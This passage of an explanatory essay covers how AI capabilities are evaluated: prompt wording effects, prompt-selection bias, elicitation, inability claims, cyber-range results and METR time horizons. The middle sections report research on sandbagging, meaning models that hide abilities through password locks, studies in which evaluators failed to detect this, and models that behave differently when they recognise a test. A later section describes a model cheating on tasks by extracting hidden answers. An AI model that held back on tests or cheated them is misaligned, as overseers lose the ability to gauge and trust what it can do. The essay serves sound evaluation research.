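Closed models are a larger problem, because some companies do not readily let outsiders fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues reply that the companies are at fault. That may be fair, but evaluators still have to compare the models. They can put the same worked examples in every prompt, although this prepares models less well than fine-tuning. In the train-before-test study, five examples raised average tau from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. Comparisons between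 closed models will therefore probably keep mixing ability with preparation. It is also uncertain how large the effect is for today's leading models, since these studies trained open models, most of them small.

### How much does wording matter?

A prompt can also prepare a model for a test. *The Wording Effect* (2026) measures how much a model's results depend on how questions are phrased. It changes a problem's wording, names, tone or sentence structure, checks that the correct answer stays the same, and counts how many of the model's answers become right or wrong. An average can hide these changes. If a model gets 140 of 200 questions right, and rewording them makes 15 wrong answers right and 15 right answers wrong, it still scores 70%. The paper therefore also reports a model's best and worst accuracy across phrasings. Evaluators should repeat the original wording too, because a model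 may give different answers to an identical prompt.

The wording of instructions can also affect scores. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), researchers sent Google's Gemma 3 about 1.66 million requests to score academic papers. Scores from prompts with the same meaning differed substantially in how closely they matched a reference set, and some of the differences seemed too large to be due to chance.

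Developers may report the score from whichever prompt worked best. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It found that most models' published scores were above their median score across a range of plausible prompts. The paper calls selectively reporting a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", but points out that it need not be deliberate, since a developer might publish the score from the prompt that did best during development.

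The choice of prompt can also decide which model appears to be better. *The Wording Effect* cites a study in which optimising the prompts changed which model ranked first on a leaderboard. To compare models' best performance fairly, evaluators should spend the same effort on finding a prompt for each model, just as train-before-test gives each model the same training.

### Choosing a prompt and scoring it

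As in the earlier example with 20 prompts, the best of many prompts tends to score higher on the items used to choose it than it would on new items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse.

If all the prompts are equally good, the best score will exceed the true success rate by an average of about

k × √(p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n)

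Here p is the true success rate, n is the number of items and r is the correlation between two prompts' results across items. The factor k grows with the number of prompts, from about 1.5 for 10 prompts to 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. The correlation matters because an easy set of items raises every prompt's score without helping to determine which prompt scores highest.

Suppose the true rate is 70%, there are 200 items and r is 0.7. The best of 20 prompts will score about 3.3 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 4.5 points. With 2,000 items, the average overestimate for the best of 20 falls to about 1 point.

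When researchers try many prompts and report the best one, its apparent improvement can be smaller than chance alone would produce. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested 36 prompts on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, and measured each prompt's accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst. The best prompt beat the original by 1.9 points. But if none of the 36 had been better than the original, the best would still have beaten it by 2.7 points by chance.

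Scoring the chosen prompt on items that weren't used to select it removes the bias. Train-before-test has the same safeguard, because it uses validation questions to choose the learning rate and test questions for the reported score.

To support a claim about new tasks, the evaluator has to split the tasks, rather than the items within each task, between tuning and testing. Suppose a prompt search finds that "Answer only True or False" improves results on Boolean expressions. The improvement will hold on new Boolean expressions, but the instruction will ruin the answers to date puzzles, which the evaluator would discover only by testing on other tasks.

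Holding out tasks makes the estimate less precise. In the earlier example with 20 tasks, choosing a prompt on 10 and scoring it on the other 10 raises the standard error for the class average from 3.6 points to 5.1. To score the model on all 20 tasks, the evaluator can divide them into five groups of four, choose a prompt using four of the groups, score it on the remaining group, and repeat until each group has been used for scoring once. The chosen prompt may differ each time, so the average measures how well the model does with prompts chosen this way, rather than how well any one prompt works.

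*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents SIREN, which also scores the outcome of a prompt search on held-out parts of a benchmark. On mathematics questions from MMLU Pro, its estimates were 0.03 to 0.09 points too low. The paper compares it with PromptEval, which estimates the scores of a fixed set of prompts from only some of the possible answers. PromptEval's errors ranged from 8.75 points too low to 1.93 points too high, but its designers did not intend it to correct for choosing the winning prompt.

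## When does failure on many tasks show that a model cannot do them?

Better prompts and further training can turn a model's failures into successes, so failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model that reliably solves new problems of some kind, without copying leaked answers, can solve them. But when a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have used the prompts or training it needed to succeed. A failure is evidence of inability only to the extent that a model with the ability would have passed the same test.

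Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a large change of this kind. On CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of one common type. In a new scaffold built by Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The original 5% was accurate for the first scaffold but far too low as an estimate of what the model could do.

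### Many failures with one cause

Suppose evaluators think a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and their method would bring the ability out 80% of the time if it were there. After one failure, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5)

or about 17%. Now suppose they try ten tasks that all need the ability. If the method works or fails independently on each task, ten failures lower the chance to about one in ten million. But if the method fails for a reason that affects every task, such as a scaffold that cuts off long answers, ten failures tell them no more than one did, and the chance is still 17%.

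Real evaluations fall somewhere in between, and usually nobody knows where. Evaluators can at least use more than one scaffold or prompting method, and check that each works on tasks they know the model can do.

Failures on long tasks often share a cause. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out that simulated attacks on computer networks can't show whether a model fails because it lacks security skills or because it can't keep to a plan over a long attack. If the trouble is planning, failures on many networks are weak evidence that the model lacks security skills.

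### Three assumptions

Evaluators most often need to show inability when they test for dangerous abilities. They list the ways in which a model could cause harm, choose simpler test tasks to stand in for each, and try to get the model to do them. If it fails, they conclude that it can't cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three assumptions behind this conclusion:

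1. The evaluators have listed every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
2. The test tasks are necessary, so a model that can't do them can't do the dangerous task either.
3. The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities adequately.

The same assumptions apply to harmless abilities. An evaluator might argue that a model can't keep a company's accounts because it makes mistakes when adding long columns of figures. The argument fails if the model can use a spreadsheet, because it then doesn't need to add unaided. Even when a step is necessary, a narrow failure on it may not last. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model might learn a missing skill during the task, from material it reads.

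All three assumptions also have to be true. An evaluator who is 90% confident in each, and treats them as independent, can be only 73% confident that all three are true. If any of them is false, the model may still lack the ability, but the test results no longer show that it does.

How hard the third assumption is to defend depends on the claim. To claim that criminals can't misuse a model, evaluators need only be better than the criminals at getting results from it. Evaluators may have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it, but these advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights. To claim that a model couldn't cause harm when acting on its own, evaluators have to get close to the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify claiming this. They want regulators to require developers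 to publish and defend all these assumptions, and to stop development if the defence is inadequate.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests of behaviour cannot set upper bounds on what a model can do. That seems right for claims that a model cannot do a task under any conditions, but the conclusion is too strong for claims with stated limits. For example, a strong team of testers could, by trying and failing, support the claim that a small group with a given model and set of tools cannot do a particular task within a month.

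### Training on some tasks to find the ceiling for the rest

Redwood Research treats a capability evaluation as a way to produce such an upper bound for a particular setting. The evaluation has to allow for the people who will use the model. If 100 full-time contractors fail to get a dangerous result from the model, a lone attacker with the same access and less skill will probably fail too. The evaluation also has to allow for the model doing better in use than it did in the test.

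A model might do worse on a test than it could because it is reluctant to do anything that looks harmful, because it imitates how a person would answer instead of doing its best, or because it holds back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. General training to be helpful probably removes habits that affect many kinds of task, such as reluctance, but it may leave habits that affect only the tasks being tested.

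For such habits, Redwood Research examines an argument based on training:

1. The evaluators divide the tasks in a class into a training set and a test set.
2. They train the model to do as well as possible on the training set.
3. If the model would have underperformed on the test tasks, it would probably have underperformed on the training tasks as well.
4. Underperformance lowers the model's reward in training, so training removes it.
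5. The improvement carries over to the test tasks, so the score on them is close to the model's ceiling for the class.

The third step is weak when there are few tasks. In an example from Redwood Research, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model does badly on one of the test tasks. If the model underperforms only on that task, perhaps because it is especially important, then the training tasks did not expose the problem and the low score does not show inability.

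When tasks are split in half at random, a single exceptional task lands in the test set half the time. With two exceptional tasks, both land there in 22% of splits, and with three, all do in 8%. Starting with more tasks helps only if more of them are exceptional. A developer who splits 1,000 tasks in half still has a 50% chance of putting the only exceptional one in the test set. Random splitting therefore supports a claim about the average but not a claim about every task, which is often what a safety claim requires.

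Training the model on the exceptional task, or on very similar tasks, may teach it the task, while training on less similar tasks may not remove the underperformance. For an upper bound on what the model can do, teaching it the task is the safer error, since it makes the estimated bound too high.

The fourth step can also fail. Training rewards good work only if someone can recognise or demonstrate it, which is difficult when the model is better at the task than its trainers. Human demonstrations can make a model worse if it works best in a way that humans don't. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might lose a habit that works well for it. Training that relies on rewarding successful attempts also has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

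### Experiments with hidden abilities

To find out how well training draws out abilities, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the researchers then tried to reach that score without the password.

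In programming and mathematics, where answers are long, training on a single good worked solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others.

Other attempts to recover the hidden abilities were less successful. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, the locked models stayed well below their hidden level on several tasks, however many demonstrations they received. When the task was to explain errors in code, they stayed far below that level even with good demonstrations. Training on subjects that had never been locked did little to restore performance on the locked subjects. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the programming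 ability but did much worse at mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

Those models had about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers knew which ones were locked. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test harder by not telling the evaluators which models were locked. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless they received a password, and the other three were ordinary models, some with odd habits added as distractions. A second team had to work out which models were locked.

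With 160 hours of work but no permission to train the models, the second team classified one of the five correctly. It wrongly flagged all three ordinary models as underperforming and missed one of the two underperforming models. Different prompts raised the scores of both groups by about as much, so the team could infer very little from an improvement under a new prompt. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it classified two of the five correctly.

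Training was much better at restoring performance than at showing who had been underperforming. One of the two models held back on many tasks and the other only on a set of hacking exercises:

| Method | Model that held back broadly | Model that held back on one task |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of the tested task | Full recovery | Full recovery |
| One demonstration of a different task | Large gains in most cases | Almost no gain |
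| Training the model not to refuse requests | No gain | No gain |

The second row shows the problem with the five-and-five split in practice. After training on one science question, the first model's score on the hacking exercises rose by 17%. After training on a reasoning example, the second model improved by 7% on reasoning tasks, but its score on the hacking exercises did not change. Evaluators who trained it on the reasoning tasks and tested it on the hacking exercises would have wrongly concluded that it was bad at hacking. The second team made roughly this mistake. They had no time to train the model on the hacking exercises, took the lack of carry-over as reassuring, and classified the model as ordinary. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration of a hacking exercise would have raised its score by 35 points.

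The password raised that score by only 13 points, so training added much more than the ability the first team had hidden. Some of the extra gain may be new learning, and some may be chance, because the method keeps the stage of training with the highest test score. Such gains can be misleading. In noughts and crosses, most of the models reached nearly 100% after seeing one winning game, but their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves.

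Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, changed models' internal computation instead of training them. They gave four open models the same multiple-choice questions under two instructions, one to answer correctly and one that encouraged wrong answers. They recorded the activity of the attention heads, which carry information between different parts of the text, and found the heads whose connections to similar heads weakened most under the second instruction. Switching off those heads recovered part of the suppressed performance in all four models, and recovered more than switching off the same number of heads at random. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly.

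This is useful evidence that suppressed abilities can be recovered without teaching the models anything new. But the method chooses the heads by comparing a model whose abilities are suppressed with the same model when they aren't. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a model's abilities are suppressed can't make this comparison.

### From built cases to natural ones

These experiments support an inductive argument. A method that recovered known abilities from models that researchers had built to hide them would probably also recover abilities from a model that hides them without having been built to. If a model still fails after researchers apply such a method, it probably lacks the ability.

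The most obvious objection is that someone made all the test models underperform. A password gives the model a simple rule, which may be easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on very small models by building in the password lock from the start of training instead of adding it later. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small. How hard it is to recover a hidden ability therefore depends partly on how it came to be hidden.

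Abilities might also be harder to recover in natural cases, where nobody has deliberately locked the model. The researchers had often trained their models to be good at the task before locking it, so the ability may have been easier to recover than usual. The locked models also made real but poor attempts, which reinforcement learning could improve. Taylor and colleagues add that a model with its own reasons for holding back might adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities. Such a model might also be easier to catch if it has to reason about holding back in text that evaluators can read.

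Another objection is that the experiments work only for abilities researchers can already bring out, because the recovered score has to be compared with the score under the password. The experiments can't include an ability that no known method reveals, but a claim that a model cannot do a task has to rule out such abilities.

Single demonstrations worked on both underperforming models in the blind test, but that is only two cases, and both models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Even if they had been a random sample of all such models, the method could still fail on up to 78% of them, by the bound used earlier for held-out tasks.

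Redwood Research accepts most of these limits but argues that a few varied cases can still be strong evidence if a theory explains why the method should work. The theory is that "do not hold back" is a simple change, so a little training should produce it regardless of why the model held back. Results with passwords and single demonstrations fit this theory. The model that held back on only one task is a partial exception, because it learned the change only for the task it was trained on. For now, the induction is fairly convincing when evaluators can train on the task in question with good demonstrations, and much weaker when they have to rely on other tasks.

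### When a model recognises a test

Test problems and real ones are not exchangeable if the model can tell them apart and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems when it takes them for real work and 30% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of test problems as tests and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, it will score 38% in the test and 68% in real use. With 1,000 test problems, the 95% interval runs from 35% to 41%, far below the 68% for real use.

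Choosing the problems at random doesn't remove the effect of the test conditions, because all the problems share them, just as it wouldn't remove the effect of a strict grader who marks every answer. Nobody can estimate the size of this effect from the test scores alone.

Taylor and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which leading models showed awareness that they were being tested and behaved differently during tests. A model that recognises a test might hold back, but it might equally take more care. In 2025, Redwood Research thought that models could barely reason their way to deliberate underperformance and could not do it reliably, but those models were much weaker than today's. An evaluator can't simply correct a score for test awareness, because the correction depends on how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour then changes, and both may vary between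 models and benchmarks.

Evaluators can check whether a model does worse on problems that look like tests by giving it pairs of equally hard problems, one that looks like a test and one taken from ordinary use. Similar scores would be some reassurance. They can also compare the model's score with a forecast based on its results on other tasks. If the forecast is about 60% and the model gets 20%, they should find out why before concluding that it lacks the ability. This second check works only for abilities that other results predict well. Nobody has much idea what score to expect on a task unlike any tried before, so a suspiciously low one would not stand out.

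Training may not solve the problem, because a model could also recognise training, do well on tasks that look like it, and still hold back elsewhere. The blind test did not examine this, because its models followed a fixed rule and did not have to judge their situation.

### How long a negative result lasts

Even a sound claim of inability applies only to a particular model, with the tools and methods available at the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how quickly such claims can go out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in.

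OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for its successors:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

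The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Anyone who had judged the next OpenAI model's abilities by GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been wrong.

Those failures didn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the separate skills, either. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's report on its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network-attack challenges and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-6 Astra did modestly better on these short tasks, scoring 100% on both sets, but it also succeeded on every attempt at the long task, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never completed.

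The test conditions also limit what the successes show. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, which is right for finding out what a model can do but means that the results do not describe the public versions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. All 12 runs were on the same network, so they show that the model reliably succeeds there but are much weaker evidence about how many other networks it could break into. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's own fully hardened targets, which may reflect tougher targets, a different scaffold or less time.

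Developers sometimes word their claims to allow for this. In a preliminary assessment of Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" its highest level of cyber capability, Critical. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. By the time GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November, OpenAI had rated it Critical. The AI Security Institute said its own results supported that rating for both Astra models.

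Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve, since older results become outdated. This works while the model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can restrict it if a later test shows that it can do the task. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who finds a better method can use it on the old model, and nobody can withdraw the model.

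## Can the results be extended to longer and harder tasks?

GPT-5.6 Sol did well on short hacking exercises but never completed the long attack on Zero Energy, so evaluators can't assume that success on short tasks carries over to long ones. They need to know how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The best-known measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which summarises a model's results on more than 200 tasks as a 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines this as the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

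The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, but debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another fault, can be a single task of many hours.

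### From task results to a time horizon

The method has five steps:

1. Collect tasks that a computer can score. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
2. Time skilled people on each task and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For example, successes in 1, 2 and 4 hours give a human time of 2 hours. If METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.
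3. Run the model on each task, usually six to eight times, and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is

p = σ(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. It is the curve of item response theory, with human time in place of a difficulty estimated from other models' answers.

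Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7, meaning its log-odds of success fall by 0.7 each time task length doubles. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.4 and the predicted success rate is about 20%. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39, which the model reaches about two doublings (1.39/0.7) below 60 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about 15 minutes. With the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.4, the 80% horizon would be only about 5 minutes.

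A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

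To calculate a confidence interval, METR resamples the task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts, and refits the curve each time. Resampling whole families accounts for near-duplicate tasks. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine variants of a task together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

People often ask for a time horizon at 99% reliability, since few would hand over important work to a system that fails half the time. METR replies that measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the earlier bound for perfect records, a model would have to pass about 300 independent tasks of a given length, with no failures, to establish a 99% success rate at that length.

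### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

METR used the original suite of 170 tasks to measure 33 models released between 2019 and November 2025. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months over that period. In a progress report, METR (2026) noted that the tasks driving these estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, which was becoming too short.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the revision. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of them. These are some of the 50% horizons, with 95% intervals:

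| Model | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |

The extra long tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 considerably, but estimates for newer models were soon imprecise again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview came next, at 16 hours or more, and The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

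GPT-5.6 Sol posed a further problem because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In its report on the model, METR (2026) gave three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
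| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these robust. The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, while counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

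METR published a new round of results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

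The same month, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. Such evidence can be good for determining which model is better, but it does not show the length of tasks the better model can complete.

### Between the tested lengths

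The curve is safest to use for predicting success on new tasks whose length falls within the tested range. These predictions assume that the new tasks resemble the tested ones and that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time. Evaluators can check the second assumption against the data.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line relating human time to difficulty with a flexible curve and let each task have its own difficulty. Difficulty for the models rose in nearly a straight line over most of the range but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curves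 also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. Since GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, some of the apparent progress soon after GPT-4 probably came from crossing this flat stretch.

*How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, criticises METR for assuming the logistic shape. When METR (2026) tried about ten alternative modelling choices on Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Across recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

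The logistic curve is too sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. Even a few can make the fitted curve much flatter, so that it crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's headline figure, its 50% horizon, fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

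METR replies that most alternatives stay within the published intervals, which is true but a weak defence because the intervals are so wide. Its test on held-out tasks is a better defence. METR fitted each curve without one family of tasks, then predicted the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, so the logistic shape did reasonably well, although METR's separate slopes for each model seem to add noise. Nguyen and Fithian also kept a shared slope and improved on the straight line.

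### Beyond the longest task

No task in the 228-task suite takes longer than 30 hours. To predict success on a 100-hour task, an evaluator has to assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond 30 hours, where there are no results to check the assumption.

A simple alternative shows how much depends on this. Suppose a model has a constant risk of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, so its success rate halves with every additional 60 minutes of task length. Its 50% horizon is 60 minutes, the same as in the logistic example:

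| Human time | Logistic curve, slope 0.7 | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 0.002% |

If the longest task tested took two hours, it would take a lot of data to tell these curves apart, yet at 16 hours one predicts thousands of times as many successes as the other. Both curves could also be wrong. A model that notices and fixes its own mistakes might do better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure implies, and a model that loses track of its plan might do worse than either curve predicts.

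For very capable models, even the 50% point lies beyond the data. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its 50% horizon would be about 21 hours with a slope of 1.0, about 32 hours with a slope of 0.7, and about 88 hours with a slope of 0.4. The slope has to be estimated from results on shorter tasks, so small errors in the slope lead to large errors in the horizon.

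Critics often complain that METR has too few long tasks, and METR agrees. It has added longer tasks and marked the range in which it does not trust its own figures. But long tasks are expensive to time, and models have been improving faster than METR could extend its task suite.

### From tested models to future ones

Extending the trend to future models is a different kind of inference, because it generalises across models rather than tasks. The forecaster has to assume that whatever made horizons grow will keep doing so at the same rate. People rely on this trend a good deal. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

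METR fits each model's horizon without using its release date, so the exponential growth is a finding and isn't built into the method. When Kwa and colleagues compared trends for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But a good fit to past models doesn't explain the growth, so it is little help in predicting when the growth might speed up or slow down.

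The forecast also depends on where the trend starts. From METR's data, the doubling time is about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, these rates give horizons a year later of about 44, 83 and 206 hours. All three exceed the longest task in the suite, so results on the suite could not have shown which was right.

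Such a forecast can fail quickly. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, which was already a little above the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

Some errors affect growth rates less than they affect the horizons. If every recorded human time were twice the true time, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the human times in several ways and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

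Errors that grow with task length do not cancel in this way. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the estimated trend too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Random error has the opposite effect, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which makes recent horizons too long and estimated growth too fast.

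### Whose time, and which tasks?

A time horizon in hours depends on who was timed. METR's contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended leading universities. But they don't know the project when they start a task, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. METR acknowledges this and advises readers to interpret a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

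The task times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates for tasks without timings fall within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no valid timings. When METR tried to correct for this noise, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by roughly 25% to 40% with METR's current logistic curve, but by 3% to 6% with a logistic curve that has the same slope for every model. METR calls the correction very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

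Another correction would raise the horizons. METR averages completion times from successful human attempts only, which leaves out people who gave up and might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Plausible corrections of this size go in both directions, so it would be unwise to read much into the difference between a horizon of 8 hours and one of 12.

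The choice of tasks matters at least as much. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise a model's horizon by doing well on a few tasks of particular lengths. When METR removed the public tasks as a check, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the change for most other models was 5% to 10%. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised those from RE-Bench.

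METR considers the task distribution the largest source of uncertainty and says that its intervals include it. The intervals cover this uncertainty only for the kinds of tasks in the suite, because resampling can't produce other kinds. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes on the revised suite, which is below the original interval. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

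### Messier tasks and other domains

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with complete instructions and a definite test of success. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their suite. METR later found that performance was also much lower when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Both findings suggest that agents have a shorter horizon on messy work than on clean tasks.

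METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to benchmarks in other fields. Horizons also rose roughly exponentially in those fields, but their levels differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model with a ten-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only a few minutes in some other kind of work.

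The comparison rests on weaker data than the software estimates. For many benchmarks, only an overall score is available, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for these benchmarks, the average from its own suite. Where more detailed scores were available, it estimated the slope and left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. With a slope of 0.25 and a horizon of 60 minutes, a model would still succeed on 38% of four-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon would be little more than a minute. Length is a very poor predictor of difficulty in such a domain. Leaving these benchmarks out is reasonable, but it means the finding of similar trends covers only domains in which human time predicts success fairly well.

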